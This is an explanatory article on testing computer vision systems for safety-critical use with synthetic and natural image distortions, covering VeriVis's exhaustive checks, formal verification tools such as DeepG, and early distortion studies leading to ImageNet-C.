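# Blur, Occlusion, Reflection and Other Image Distortions as Tests of Computer Vision in Safety-Critical Use

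## What a distortion test does and what it can show

Computer vision is the use of software to extract information from images, such as whether a photograph contains a car, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or which part of a scan is tumour. Carmakers and hospitals use this software where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Their cameras can get dirty, shake or point at the sun, and engineers want to know beforehand how the software will behave when that happens. One way to find out is to blur, darken or partly cover an ordinary image and check whether the output stays correct.

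A distortion is any change to an image that alters its pixels but not what it shows. Papers also call it a corruption, perturbation or transformation. A distortion is synthetic if software applied it to an existing image, and natural if the scene, weather, lens or sensor caused it as the camera took the picture.

### Images, tasks and scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a grey image, each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each holds three such numbers, for red, green and blue. A synthetic distortion changes these numbers by arithmetic. For instance, adding 40 to every pixel brightens the picture, but the software caps each value at 255, so a pixel at 230 becomes 255 instead of 270. Bright areas, such as sky, lose detail because pixels that had different values now have the same one.

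Nobody can test a vision system on every possible image. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues put the number of different grey images of 640 by 480 pixels at about 10^739,811. Testers therefore start with pictures they already have and add distortions they expect the camera to encounter.

Three tasks account for most of the tests, each with its own usual score:

- In classification the system gives the whole image one label, such as "lorry". The score is accuracy, the share of images with the right label.
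- In object detection the system draws a box around each object and names it. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of the system's boxes that are right with the share of the real objects that it found.
- In segmentation the system labels every pixel, so that road, pavement and person each become a region. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and the true region share, divided by the area that the two cover together.

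Detection also relies on IoU, which is used to decide whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one to count. The usual threshold is 0.5, as Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*.

### One image through a test

Suppose an engineer is testing a classifier with a photograph of a lorry on a motorway. The engineer runs the classifier on the clean photograph and records the output. Software then makes five blurred copies, one at each of five severity levels, which are numbered settings for the strength of the distortion. The engineer runs the classifier on each copy and compares the output with the one for the clean photograph. A distorted image is called a violation if the classifier's output for it breaks the stated requirement.

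A distortion test can compare a system's answers on distorted images with either the true labels or the system's own answers on the clean images. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) name the resulting criteria correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation. Correctness-preservation requires the system to score at least as high against the true labels on the distorted images as on the clean ones. Prediction-preservation requires it to give the same answer on a distorted image as on the clean version. People have to produce true labels, but prediction-preservation needs none, so an engineer can check it on a million frames of unlabelled road video.

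A classifier can satisfy the prediction-preservation criterion and still be wrong on every image. If it labels a lorry "bridge" in the clean photograph and in all five blurred copies, it has no violations but is wrong six times out of six. Tung and colleagues give the extreme case for detection, in which a detector that finds nothing in either of two similar images has 0% accuracy and 100% consistency.

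Correctness-preservation also has a weakness, because a system that scores poorly on clean images only has to match that poor score on distorted ones. Hu and colleagues illustrate their definitions by testing ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50 gets a third of the originals and a third of the copies right, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its original answer on five of the six copies, and the target, which they take from the three most lightly altered copies, is three out of three. A result under either criterion means little unless the system's accuracy is reported with it.

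Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort the possible outcomes for one image and its distorted copy into five:

| Outcome | Clean image | Distorted image | Same answer on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | yes |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | no |
| Correction | wrong | right | no |
| Persistent error | wrong | wrong | yes |
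| Changed error | wrong | wrong | no |

The lorry labelled "bridge" is a persistent error. The table also shows why a small fall in accuracy can hide many changed answers. The fall equals the harmful flips minus the corrections, so if a distortion causes 50 harmful flips and 40 corrections among 1,000 images, accuracy drops by one percentage point although at least 90 answers changed.

Some testers allow a system's answer on a distorted image to differ from its answer on the clean one by a set margin. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) accept a classifier's top label on the distorted image if it was among the top *k* labels on the clean one. For software that steers a car, they accept any steering angle within a distance *t* of the angle it chose for the clean image. A larger *k* or *t* can only lower the number of violations, so the count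 is hard to interpret without knowing the value used.

### The families of distortion

The physical causes in the next table come mostly from *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) and *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, the documentation for NRTK, a software toolkit that simulates such faults.

| Family | What the software does | What has a similar effect in the world |
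|---|---|---|
| Noise | changes each pixel by a random amount | a sensor in dim light, or an overheated one |
| Blur | mixes each pixel with its neighbours | movement during the exposure, vibration, a lens out of focus |
| Morphological filtering | replaces each pixel by the minimum (erosion) or maximum (dilation) of its neighbourhood | no close match; dilation loosely resembles a strong lamp bleeding over the pixels around it |
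| Brightness and contrast | adds the same number to every pixel, or multiplies every pixel by it | too much or too little light, bad camera settings, haze |
| Occlusion | overwrites a patch of the image | dirt or water on the lens, an object standing in front of another |
| Geometric deformation | moves pixels to new positions, as in rotation, shear, scaling, shifting or elastic warping | a tilted camera, a wide-angle lens, turbulent air |

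Morphological filtering differs from the other distortions because no weather or lens fault produces it. Erosion replaces each pixel with the minimum value in its neighbourhood, which makes a white lane marking thinner, while dilation makes the marking thicker. It is therefore harder to say what passing an erosion test means for a car on a road than what passing a blur test means.

Real conditions also mix the families of distortion. Fog both lowers contrast and hides distant objects, and a raindrop on the lens blurs one region while covering another. Some distortions arise only after the camera captures the image, such as the JPEG compression damage that Wang and colleagues include.

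### Two meanings of "reflection"

"Reflection" ordinarily means light bouncing off a surface, but in some test reports it means flipping the image. Pei and colleagues, for example, list "reflection" as a transformation that flips the image left to right, top to bottom, or both. This kind of flip is called mirroring below.

Glare is light from the sun, a lamp or a shiny surface that washes out part of the image. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlights at night, and light reflected off snow or ice as the usual sources of glare for a vehicle's camera.

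A system can pass a mirroring test and fail a glare test because only glare removes information from the image. Mirroring moves pixels without changing their values, so it tests whether the system depends on which side things are on. Glare pushes pixels to the maximum value of 255 and erases what was there, which tests whether the rest of the picture is enough. Mirroring does not fit neatly under the definition of a distortion, since it can change what an image shows, such as by turning a sign for a left bend into a sign for a right bend. Pei and colleagues leave mirroring out for self-driving cars because they consider it unrealistic.

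Shiny surfaces cause another problem that neither test covers. The hazard list of Zendel and colleagues includes a mirrored scene that the software takes for a real one, and the full *CV-HAZOP Checklist* adds mirrors that create what look like additional light sources. The image may be perfectly sharp, but the software can still mistake a car's reflection for a second car.

### Attacks and wider shifts

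An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to fool a model. In a typical attack, an algorithm adjusts an image's pixels by tiny amounts until the network gives a wrong answer, though the image looks the same to a person. The adjustments depend on knowledge of the particular model, some of which an attacker can gain by querying it from outside, whereas fog does not depend on the model. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, separates adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise spontaneously where the system operates. Passing a test on blur and noise therefore gives no evidence of whether a model would withstand an attack.

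A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it later processes. Distortions can cause one, but so can new road layouts, unfamiliar vehicles or a higher camera position. Wang and colleagues mention a medical model that learned from one hospital's images and then does badly on images from another hospital's equipment. In a synthetic distortion test, every distorted image has a clean version that is identical except for the distortion, so the tester can attribute a change in the output to the distortion. Photographs from a second hospital have no such matching versions, and the patients, machines and disease rates may all differ at once. Usage of the term "distribution shift" varies. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts lighting and weather as distribution shift but treats noisy and spatially distorted inputs separately.

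### Robustness, reliability and safety

Robustness is how little a system's output worsens when its input is distorted. Reliability is how often the system does its job correctly under the conditions it will meet in use. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. It uses definitions from an international standard, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and a reliable one can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions.

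Two invented classifiers show the difference between robustness and reliability. The first is right on 60% of clean images and 59% of blurred ones, so it is very robust to blur but too inaccurate to rely on. The second is right on 99% of images in clear weather and 90% in fog. It will be right on about 98.9% of images on a road with fog 1% of the time, and on 94.5% on a coast road with fog half the time. Its robustness to fog is the same on both roads, but it is less reliable on the coast road because fog is more common there. A distortion test does not measure how often fog occurs.

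A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Safety therefore depends on the consequences of errors, but a missed litter bin and a missed child can count the same in a detection score. A car that is good at detecting when its camera images are too poor to rely on (degradation detection) may also slow down and stay safe on images where its vision fails.

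Zendel and colleagues observe that safety engineers use "robustness" to mean the safe handling of abnormal input, while vision researchers mostly mean a statistical property. Hu and colleagues call their criteria reliability requirements, but they check robustness in the sense above.

### What every tester has to choose

A tester must first decide which distortions to include. Zendel and colleagues tried to make this choice systematic with HAZOP, the hazard and operability analysis that chemical engineers use. They divided vision into seven locations, from the light source to the algorithm, described these by 52 parameters, and applied 17 guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each parameter. The 884 combinations gave 947 meaningful entries, since one combination can have several meanings. Hu and colleagues used this list to filter 50 transformations from existing software. They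 found 45 that matched a hazard and kept the 31 whose strength they could vary continuously. From these they tested eight, one for each hazard entry concerned, which kept the testing manageable but left most of the 947 entries untested.

A distortion's strength can't be judged from its setting alone, because the same increase in brightness can help a viewer see an object in a dark photograph and hide it in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how much the image visibly changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the limit at the point where human performance drops. About 2,000 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. For artificial frost, the resulting requirement is that a system's accuracy should hold up to a visual change of 0.84. In video, where the distortion appears and how long it lasts also matter. *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a test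 of driving models, has five severity levels. It applies glare and occlusion only to the front camera, where the hazard is visible, and fog and rain to all three front-facing cameras. A persistent distortion affects all four frames that the model receives, while a sudden one affects only the latest.

The tester then has to decide how much each distortion counts toward the overall score. A plain average gives frost and motion blur equal weight, which suits few places. A tester could instead weight each distortion by how often it occurs or by the harm a mistake would do. Another option, used by the ImageNet-C benchmark, is to scale each error by that of an older reference network.

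What counts as failure depends partly on which of the two pass criteria is used, but also on how results are combined across settings and sometimes on the system's confidence. Pei and colleagues count a system as safe on an image only if it passes at every setting in the chosen range, whereas a benchmark would usually report an average. Wei and colleagues point out that an answer may stay correct while the system's confidence falls below the threshold for accepting it, so a correct answer goes unused even though accuracy is unchanged.

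Last, the distortions can be synthetic or natural. Synthetic distortions are cheap to produce, the tester knows their exact strength, and each distorted image comes with its undistorted original. Natural distortions include effects that the software's formula leaves out, but the tester has to wait for conditions such as fog, and a matching photograph of the same street without fog is hard to get. One compromise is to display a known image on a screen, or print it, and photograph it again under controlled conditions. This uses a real camera and real light, but the camera is still photographing a picture of a street.

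## Twelve transformations checked at every setting: VeriVis

A classifier tested at five severity levels of blur may pass at the second and third levels but fail somewhere between them. VeriVis, a tool that Pei and colleagues built in 2017, catches such failures by running the vision system on every different image that a transformation can produce within a chosen range. If the output meets the requirement every time, they call the system "locally safe" for that photograph. The result applies only to that photograph, transformation and range. VeriVis only feeds in images and reads the outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose inner workings are secret.

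### The twelve transformations

Four of the transformations compute each pixel from a square block around it, *c* pixels wide. Contrast and brightness change each pixel using only its own value, and the other six cover or move pixels. In the table, *p* is a pixel's original value and (*i*, *j*) is its position. The last column gives the largest number of settings VeriVis has to check for one 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

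| Transformation | New value or new position | Tested range | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | mean of the block | *c* from 2 to 10 | 9 |
| Median smoothing | middle value of the block | *c* from 2 to 10, odd widths only | 4 |
| Erosion | smallest value in the block | *c* from 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Dilation | largest value in the block | *c* from 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Contrast | *c* × *p* | *c* from 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
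| Brightness | *p* + *c* | *c* from −100 to 100 | 200 |
| Occlusion | a fixed mask overwrites the pixels under it | every position of the mask | 33,856 |
| Rotation | (*i* cos *c* − *j* sin *c*, *i* sin *c* + *j* cos *c*) | *c* from −2° to 2° | 95,496 |
| Shear | (*i* + *c*₁*j*, *j* + *c*₂*i*) | *c*₁, *c*₂ from −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 |
| Scale | (*c*₁*i*, *c*₂*j*) | *c*₁, *c*₂ from 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 |
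| Translation | (*i* + *c*₁, *j* + *c*₂) | *c*₁, *c*₂ from −10 to 10 pixels | 400 |
| Mirroring | (−*i*, *j*), (*i*, −*j*) or (−*i*, −*j*) | all three | 3 |

A 5 by 5 pixel image with a bright patch in one corner is enough to work through erosion and dilation by hand. The block is 3 pixels wide and, at the border, includes only pixels inside the image.

```
Original                 Erosion                  Dilation
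200 200 200  30  30      150 150  30  30  30      200 200 200 200  30
200 150 200  30  30      150 150  30  30  30      200 200 200 200  30
200 200 200  30  30       30  30  30  30  30      200 200 200 200  30
 30  30  30  30  30       30  30  30  30  30      200 200 200 200  30
 30  30  30  30  30       30  30  30  30  30       30  30  30  30  30
```

The pixel in the third row and third column starts at 200. Its block holds 150, 200 and 30 in the top row, 200, 200 and 30 in the middle row, and three 30s in the bottom row. Erosion replaces the pixel with the smallest value in the block, 30, which makes it dark. Dilation uses the largest value, 200, so the pixel stays bright. Average smoothing changes it to 100, because the nine values add up to 900. Median smoothing changes it to 30, because five of the nine values are 30.

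Across the whole image, erosion shrinks the patch from nine pixels to four, and dilation enlarges it to sixteen. Erosion also gives all four remaining pixels the value of the one slightly darker pixel, 150. It would remove a bright line one or two pixels wide in the middle of a photograph.

The tested ranges differ a good deal in severity. A contrast gain of 2 turns every pixel with a value of 128 or more white, but the largest shear moves no pixel of a 224-pixel image by more than about 2.2 pixels in either direction. A 2° rotation moves a corner pixel by about 5.5 pixels.

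Severity also depends on image size. A 10-pixel shift is a tenth of the width of a 100-pixel-wide image but less than a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide one. The number of mask positions implies that the steering networks were tested with a mask of 21 by 21 pixels. This mask hides 4.4% of the image in the networks that take 100 by 100 pixels, and 0.9% in the one that takes 192 by 256.

### Why a continuous range gives finitely many images

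A rotation angle can be 1.3° or 1.30001°, so a range of angles contains infinitely many settings. But a digital image has only whole-number pixel positions and values, so many settings give the same image.

Brightness is the simplest case. Adding 3.2 or 3.4 to a pixel gives the same result after rounding, so only whole numbers need checking. To check contrast, Pei and colleagues use the fractions *m*/*n*, where *n* is an old pixel value and *m* a possible new one. There are at most 256 × 256 of these fractions, whatever the size of the photograph.

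Pei and colleagues illustrate rotation with an image of 3 by 3 pixels centred at (0, 0). As the image turns, the pixel at (1, 0) follows a circle of radius 1, and the software rounds its position to the nearest whole-number coordinates. At 20° the exact point is (0.94, 0.34), which rounds back to (1, 0), so the pixel stays where it was. At 30° its vertical coordinate reaches 0.5 and it jumps to (1, 1). At 60° its horizontal coordinate falls to 0.5 and it jumps to (0, 1). Over a full turn the pixel can occupy eight positions, including its original one. Only the angles at which it jumps matter, and they call these critical parameter values.

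If a pixel starts at (*i*, *j*) and its circle crosses a rounding line at (*i*′, *j*′), the critical angle *c* follows from

cos *c* = (*ii*′ + *jj*′) / (√(*i*² + *j*²) × √(*i*′² + *j*′²)).

For the jump from (1, 0) at the point (√3/2, 1/2), this gives cos *c* = √3/2, or 30°. (Pei and colleagues print the numerator as *ij* + *i*′*j*′. That must be a slip, since it would give 64° here.)

VeriVis computes these angles for every pixel, merges them into one sorted list and runs the vision system once for each. No pixel jumps at angles between neighbours on the list, so no new image can appear there. For a 224-pixel photograph, the range from −2° to 2° contains up to 95,496 critical angles, or one every 0.00004° on average.

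The amount of computation needed depends on how this list grows with the number of pixels, *n*. Computer scientists write O(*n*) for a count that grows at most in proportion to *n*, and O(1) for one that does not grow with *n*.

- Contrast, brightness and mirroring are O(1).
- Smoothing, erosion, dilation, occlusion and translation are O(*n*). A block can't be wider than the image, and a mask or a shift has at most about one possible position per pixel.
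- Rotation is O(*n*²), because each of the *n* pixels can land on at most *n* positions.
- Scale is also O(*n*²). In an image *w* pixels wide and *h* high, each of *w* columns can land on *w* columns and each of *h* rows on *h* rows. Any horizontal factor can go with any vertical one, which gives *w*²*h*² pairs.
- Shear is O(*n*³), because a pixel's horizontal landing place depends on its row as well as its column. That gives *w* × *h* × *w* horizontal settings and *w* × *h* × *h* vertical ones, and *w*³*h*³ pairs.

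These are upper bounds for unrestricted ranges. For a 224×224-pixel image, *n*³ is above 10^14, and the list stays at 250,000 only because the range of shears is very narrow.

Even so, checking every setting can be slow. On a laptop with one graphics card, checking the image classifier VGG-19 took 1.1 seconds per photograph for erosion, 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shear. At that speed, checking 100,000 photographs for shear would take almost six years.

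### What Pei and colleagues tested and found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen systems. Six were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Five were commercial image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. The other four were networks that compute a steering angle from a car's front-camera image, and they were tested on images from a competition held by the online school Udacity. For most results, the team used ten images per transformation and averaged the number of violations.

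VeriVis tested the services on only seven of the twelve transformations, because each query cost a tenth of a cent and took up to a second. Rotation could have needed 95,496 queries per photograph, which would have cost about $95 and taken a full day at the speed of Google's service.

All fifteen systems had violations. One brightness setting changed the output of Rambo, a top-ranked entry in the Udacity competition, from almost straight ahead to 25° right. A mask over part of the picture changed the output of another steering network from 4° to 44° right. Google's service labeled a photograph "spider" and an eroded copy of it "water".

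The largest experiment ran MobileNet, a compact classifier, on 100,000 ImageNet test photographs. MobileNet labels 70.7% of them correctly when they are clean. Pei and colleagues counted the photographs on which its answer stayed the same at every tested setting:

| Transformation | Settings | Photographs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Dilation | 4 | 31.0% |
| Mirroring | 3 | 32.8% |
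| Erosion | 4 | 34.6% |

The mean of these four figures is 31.7%, the number in the paper's abstract. It covers one network and four transformations with three or four settings each, and excludes the transformations with thousands of settings. In the abstract, however, it reads like an average over all the systems and transformations.

The comparison with 70.7% is also inexact, because a photograph counts as stable if MobileNet gives it the same label throughout, even a wrong one. The share that is both stable and correctly labelled under median smoothing is therefore at most 28.5%.

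Requiring a pass at every setting also produces a much lower figure than averaging would. In the ten-image experiment, MobileNet had 1.8 violations per photograph among the four settings of median smoothing, so it kept its answer on 55% of the smoothed copies. On the 100,000 photographs, it kept its answer at all four settings for 28.5%. Different photographs may explain some of the gap, but the rule also lowers the figure because a photograph that fails only at the widest block counts as a failure. Averaging over severity levels would count the three settings it passed.

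### Counting violations

Pei and colleagues report the number of violations per image, and which transformation looks dangerous depends largely on this choice. The next table shows their counts for VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, and each count as a share of the settings. These shares are based on the maximum number of settings, so some true shares may be slightly higher.

| Transformation | Violations per image | Settings | Share |
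|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 20,863 | 244,036 | 9% |
| Rotation | 8,782.8 | 95,496 | 9% |
| Contrast | 5,359.1 | 32,512 | 16% |
| Occlusion | 4,635.4 | 33,856 | 14% |
| Shear | 710.5 | 250,000 | 0.3% |
| Translation | 56.2 | 400 | 14% |
| Brightness | 39.4 | 200 | 20% |
| Average smoothing | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Median smoothing | 2.7 | 4 | 68% |
| Dilation | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Erosion | 1.3 | 4 | 33% |
| Mirroring | 1.3 | 3 | 43% |

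The share of settings that cause violations suggests that smoothing is a greater concern than scale or rotation, even though it causes fewer violations in total. Average smoothing causes 5 violations in 9 settings, while rotation causes 8,782.8 in at most 95,496. Many of the rotation violations are nearly the same image, because images at neighbouring critical angles differ by only a few displaced pixels. Thousands of violations could come from a single range of angles, such as 1.7° to 2°.

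The shares also have a weakness because they depend on the range tested. Smoothing over a block 10 pixels wide is heavy blur, while a 2° turn is barely visible, so VGG-16's shares of 56% for blur and 9% for rotation do not show that it is more sensitive to blur in general. For one of the steering networks, widening the rotation range from ±2° to ±3° raised the average number of violations from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. Violations grew 2.6-fold while the range grew by half, so the added angles were harder than the original ones.

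The same problem affects comparisons between systems. Rambo has 7,818.5 rotation violations per image, while Dave-orig, a steering network modelled on a design by the chipmaker Nvidia, has 1,207. But Rambo takes larger images, which have up to 106,722 critical angles, compared with 8,370 for Dave-orig. Rambo fails at 7% of these angles and Dave-orig at 14%.

Using the wrong number of settings distorts the shares just as much. In their introduction, Pei and colleagues give 95,496 settings for an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception-v3, but their own table gives 225,552. Inception-v3's 45,642.8 rotation violations are 20% of the correct number, 225,552, but would be 48% of 95,496.

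Ten images are also too few for the experiment to rank the networks. VGG-16 averages 710.5 shear violations per image and VGG-19 averages 61,592.9, although the two designs are very similar. One photograph with violations at every setting would add 25,000 to a ten-image average, so three photographs could account for the whole difference.

### Exhaustive checking and sampling

An engineer could instead try 100 random settings. Suppose VGG-16 fails on 9% of the rotations of a photograph. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly include a failure, and checking all 95,496 rotations would add little except an exact count of the failures. But if it fails on 0.3% of the shears, a sample of 100 would miss every failure about three times in four. Exhaustive checking is most useful when failures are rare, and only exhaustive checking can establish that there are none.

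Checking every setting is necessary because failures don't always begin at some strength and continue from there, so an engineer can't rely on finding a threshold. Pei and colleagues did find a threshold for average smoothing on one photograph, where MobileNet failed at every block width above 6. For brightness, passing and failing settings alternated with no obvious pattern.

The VeriVis paper also compares its method with a gradient-based search, which uses the network's internal calculations to work out which change of brightness is most likely to alter the answer. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. The ratio measures how many violations the search misses, but not how often it finds none in a photograph that has some, which matters more to an engineer who only wants to know whether a photograph has any.

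### Agreement with the clean answer

For all twelve transformations, VeriVis required the model to preserve its prediction. A classifier's top label had to stay the same, and a steering network's output could change by at most 0.1.

Under such a strict comparison, some violations are not mistakes. Google's five labels for the clean spider photograph included "spider", "arachnid" and "arthropod". If "arachnid" had ranked first for a blurred copy, VeriVis would have recorded a violation although both labels are right. ImageNet has similar cases, such as "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky". When Pei and colleagues accepted either of the top two clean labels, the number of violations dropped sharply, while accepting a third or fourth made less difference. Many violations must therefore have been swaps with the second-ranked label, and some of those would have been harmless.

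For steering, the requirement can be wrong in principle. A mirrored road bends the other way, so a network that kept its steering angle would drive off the road. Pei and colleagues left mirroring out for the steering networks because it was unrealistic, but this is a second reason to leave it out. A sensible requirement would be the same angle with the opposite sign. This might be worth testing, since it would show whether a network steers equally well in both directions.

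Translation, which VeriVis kept, has a milder form of this problem. Shifting a 100-pixel road image sideways by 10 pixels makes the car appear to be in a different place in its lane, and a good driver would steer back towards the middle. So some of the translation violations may be correct responses to the shifted image.

### Combined transformations and retraining

Because real conditions mix distortions, Pei and colleagues also combined average smoothing, brightness and translation. VeriVis checks every combination of settings. Smoothing and brightness together have 9 × 200 = 1,800 combinations, and adding translation brings the total to 720,000.

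On ten images with MobileNet, the number of violations for a combination of transformations was larger than the product of the numbers for its parts. Pei and colleagues conclude that combining transformations produces new violations, but the comparison doesn't establish this. MobileNet has on average 3.7 violations for smoothing and 23.2 for brightness. Their product, about 86, is the number of pairings in which both parts fail on their own. In about 860 pairings, at least one part fails on its own, so a count between 86 and 860 could arise without any new failures. The conclusion is still plausible, since a slight blur and a slight darkening may each be harmless but together hide an object.

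VeriVis also simulates a simple fog by smoothing a picture of fog by different amounts and laying it over the photograph. The method can therefore handle any effect that software can compute from a short list of settings, but the simulated fog is only as realistic as its formula. VeriVis found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, Google's service and a steering network.

In the last experiment, Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on distorted images that had caused violations under smoothing, brightness and translation, then counted violations again on ten test photographs. In one version the training images came from the same ten photographs, so the network could have memorised them. In the other they came from different photographs, and violations still fell by up to 60.2%. The retrained network was tested only on the three transformations used in its retraining, so the result is little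 evidence of how it would handle others, such as rotation. They also give no accuracy for the retrained network, and little can be concluded from the fall in violations without it.

### Blended pixels

VeriVis can list all rotated images because it rounds each moved pixel to the nearest position. Image software commonly blends pixels instead, usually with bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel an average of the four old pixels around the point it comes from, giving closer ones more weight.

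Suppose that point lies three tenths of the way from a pixel of 30 to a pixel of 200 in the same row. Rounding gives 30. Blending gives 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 200 = 81, and if a slightly larger angle moves the point to 0.31, the value becomes 82.7. With blending, every change of angle changes the image. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) that the set of rotated images is then uncountable, so it cannot be enumerated.

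If the software rounds the blended values back to whole numbers, the set is finite after all. But the critical angles then depend on what the photograph shows, and there are far more of them, so VeriVis's list of angles no longer covers every case. The same applies to shear, scale and shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Smoothing, erosion, dilation, mirroring and a mask at whole-number positions need no blending, so the exhaustive check still holds for them.

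### What later tools can prove

Balunović and colleagues replaced the list with an enclosure. Their tool, DeepG, finds two straight lines for each pixel such that the pixel's value stays between them at every angle in the range. It works in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and fits a line that lies below all the samples.
2. It calculates how far the true value could dip below the line between samples, using a limit on how fast the value can change.
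3. It lowers the line by that amount. In their worked example, the line 1.07 − 0.9φ becomes 0.97 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

The upper line is obtained in the same way. A second program, the verifier, then computes, layer by layer, limits on the network's scores for all images inside the enclosure at once. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is correct at every angle in the range.

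A failed proof in DeepG means less than a violation in VeriVis, because DeepG's enclosure also contains images that no rotation can produce, and one of these may block the proof. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, rotated by up to 10°, DeepG proved 87.8% of the correctly classified images safe, while an older method with a looser enclosure proved 28.4% safe for the same network. Random sampling found violations on 10.8%, so DeepG left very few images undecided. When Balunović and colleagues combined rotation, scale, contrast and brightness on handwritten digits, 100 random settings per image produced no violations, but DeepG could prove only 34% of the images safe, so it is unknown whether the other 66% are safe.

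The calculations have since become much faster. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote DeepG's steps so that a graphics card can process all pixels in parallel. On a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 74% of clean images correctly, the original and the new version both proved 65% of images safe for rotations up to 10°, but the time per image fell from 40 minutes to 1.9 seconds. On the harder TinyImageNet collection, using a network not specially trained for rotation, they proved 18% of images safe for rotations up to 5°.

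These methods treat the image as a flat sheet, but a camera that moves or turns also changes the perspective. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) cover this change for flat objects such as runways and road signs. They tested a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible, and proved it stable on 16% of the images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and on 1% for turns of up to 1°. They could prove nothing for networks that recognise traffic signs, though some of those checks ran out of time.

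Two of their side experiments are also relevant to VeriVis. On handwritten digits, the share proved stable fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°, so the result depends on the chosen range here too. The other experiment varied how the software fills the empty strip that appears when an image moves. On CIFAR-10 with turns of up to 2.5°, the share proved stable was 34% with a black strip and 42% with copied image content. Part of the apparent sensitivity to geometric changes therefore comes from the black border, which no camera would produce.

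Proofs for camera movement in realistic three-dimensional rooms cover far less. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses images of 32 by 56 pixels and movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025°.

Other work covers more kinds of image change and network output. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives limits for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows several objects in one picture to move in different ways. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), the enclosure consists of all mixtures of a set of sample images, for instance a clean one and several with motion blur or dust on the lens. This covers effects that have no simple formula,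 but not movements of the camera or the object.

A requirement can come from the task instead of from the network's answer on the clean image. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) does this for an airborne infrared wildfire detector, in work with the defence company Elbit Systems. A distant fire fills less than one pixel, and the lens spreads its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, slightly differently for each sensor. The manufacturer supplied a formula for this blur, and the team approximated it with a small neural network so that existing verifiers could handle it. They then required the detector's score to stay above the alarm threshold for every blur, position and brightness in the specified range. They also required that making a fire brighter never lower its score. The verifier settled every brightness question in under five minutes. Blur was much harder because four quantities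 vary at once instead of one.

Proofs remain difficult for networks of the size that Pei and colleagues tested. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls verification an open problem. The competition includes VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but the task is to prove that the network's answer stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change independently by small amounts. It does not include proofs for blur or rotation.

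Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. VeriVis avoids this problem by running the real system on each image. For erosion, which has four settings, checking them all takes about a second, and no further proof is needed.

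## ImageNet-C and the average over fifteen distortions

VeriVis searches one photograph at a time for failures, whereas a benchmark lets many researchers test their classifiers on the same distorted photographs and compare scores. ImageNet-C, from 2019, became the model for many later benchmarks. Its score is an average over fifteen distortions, so it depends on which distortions are included, their strengths and their weights in the average.

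### Earlier studies of blur and noise

Before ImageNet-C, each research group chose its own distortions. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs distorted by noise, blur, lower contrast or one of two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most, while JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90 grey values, the networks classified fewer than 20% of the images correctly on average, although Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise the objects easily.

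*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) found that networks failed on blurred images mainly because they had not been trained on blur, rather than because blur had removed the information they needed. VGG-16 had the right class among its top five answers for 90.9% of sharp photographs, but for only 61.0% after strong defocus blur. Brief extra training on a mix of sharp and defocused images raised the 61.0% to 87.9%, but lowered the score on horizontal motion blur from 83.3% to 80.6%. Training on blur from camera shake, which moves in many directions, improved results on every type of blur tested.

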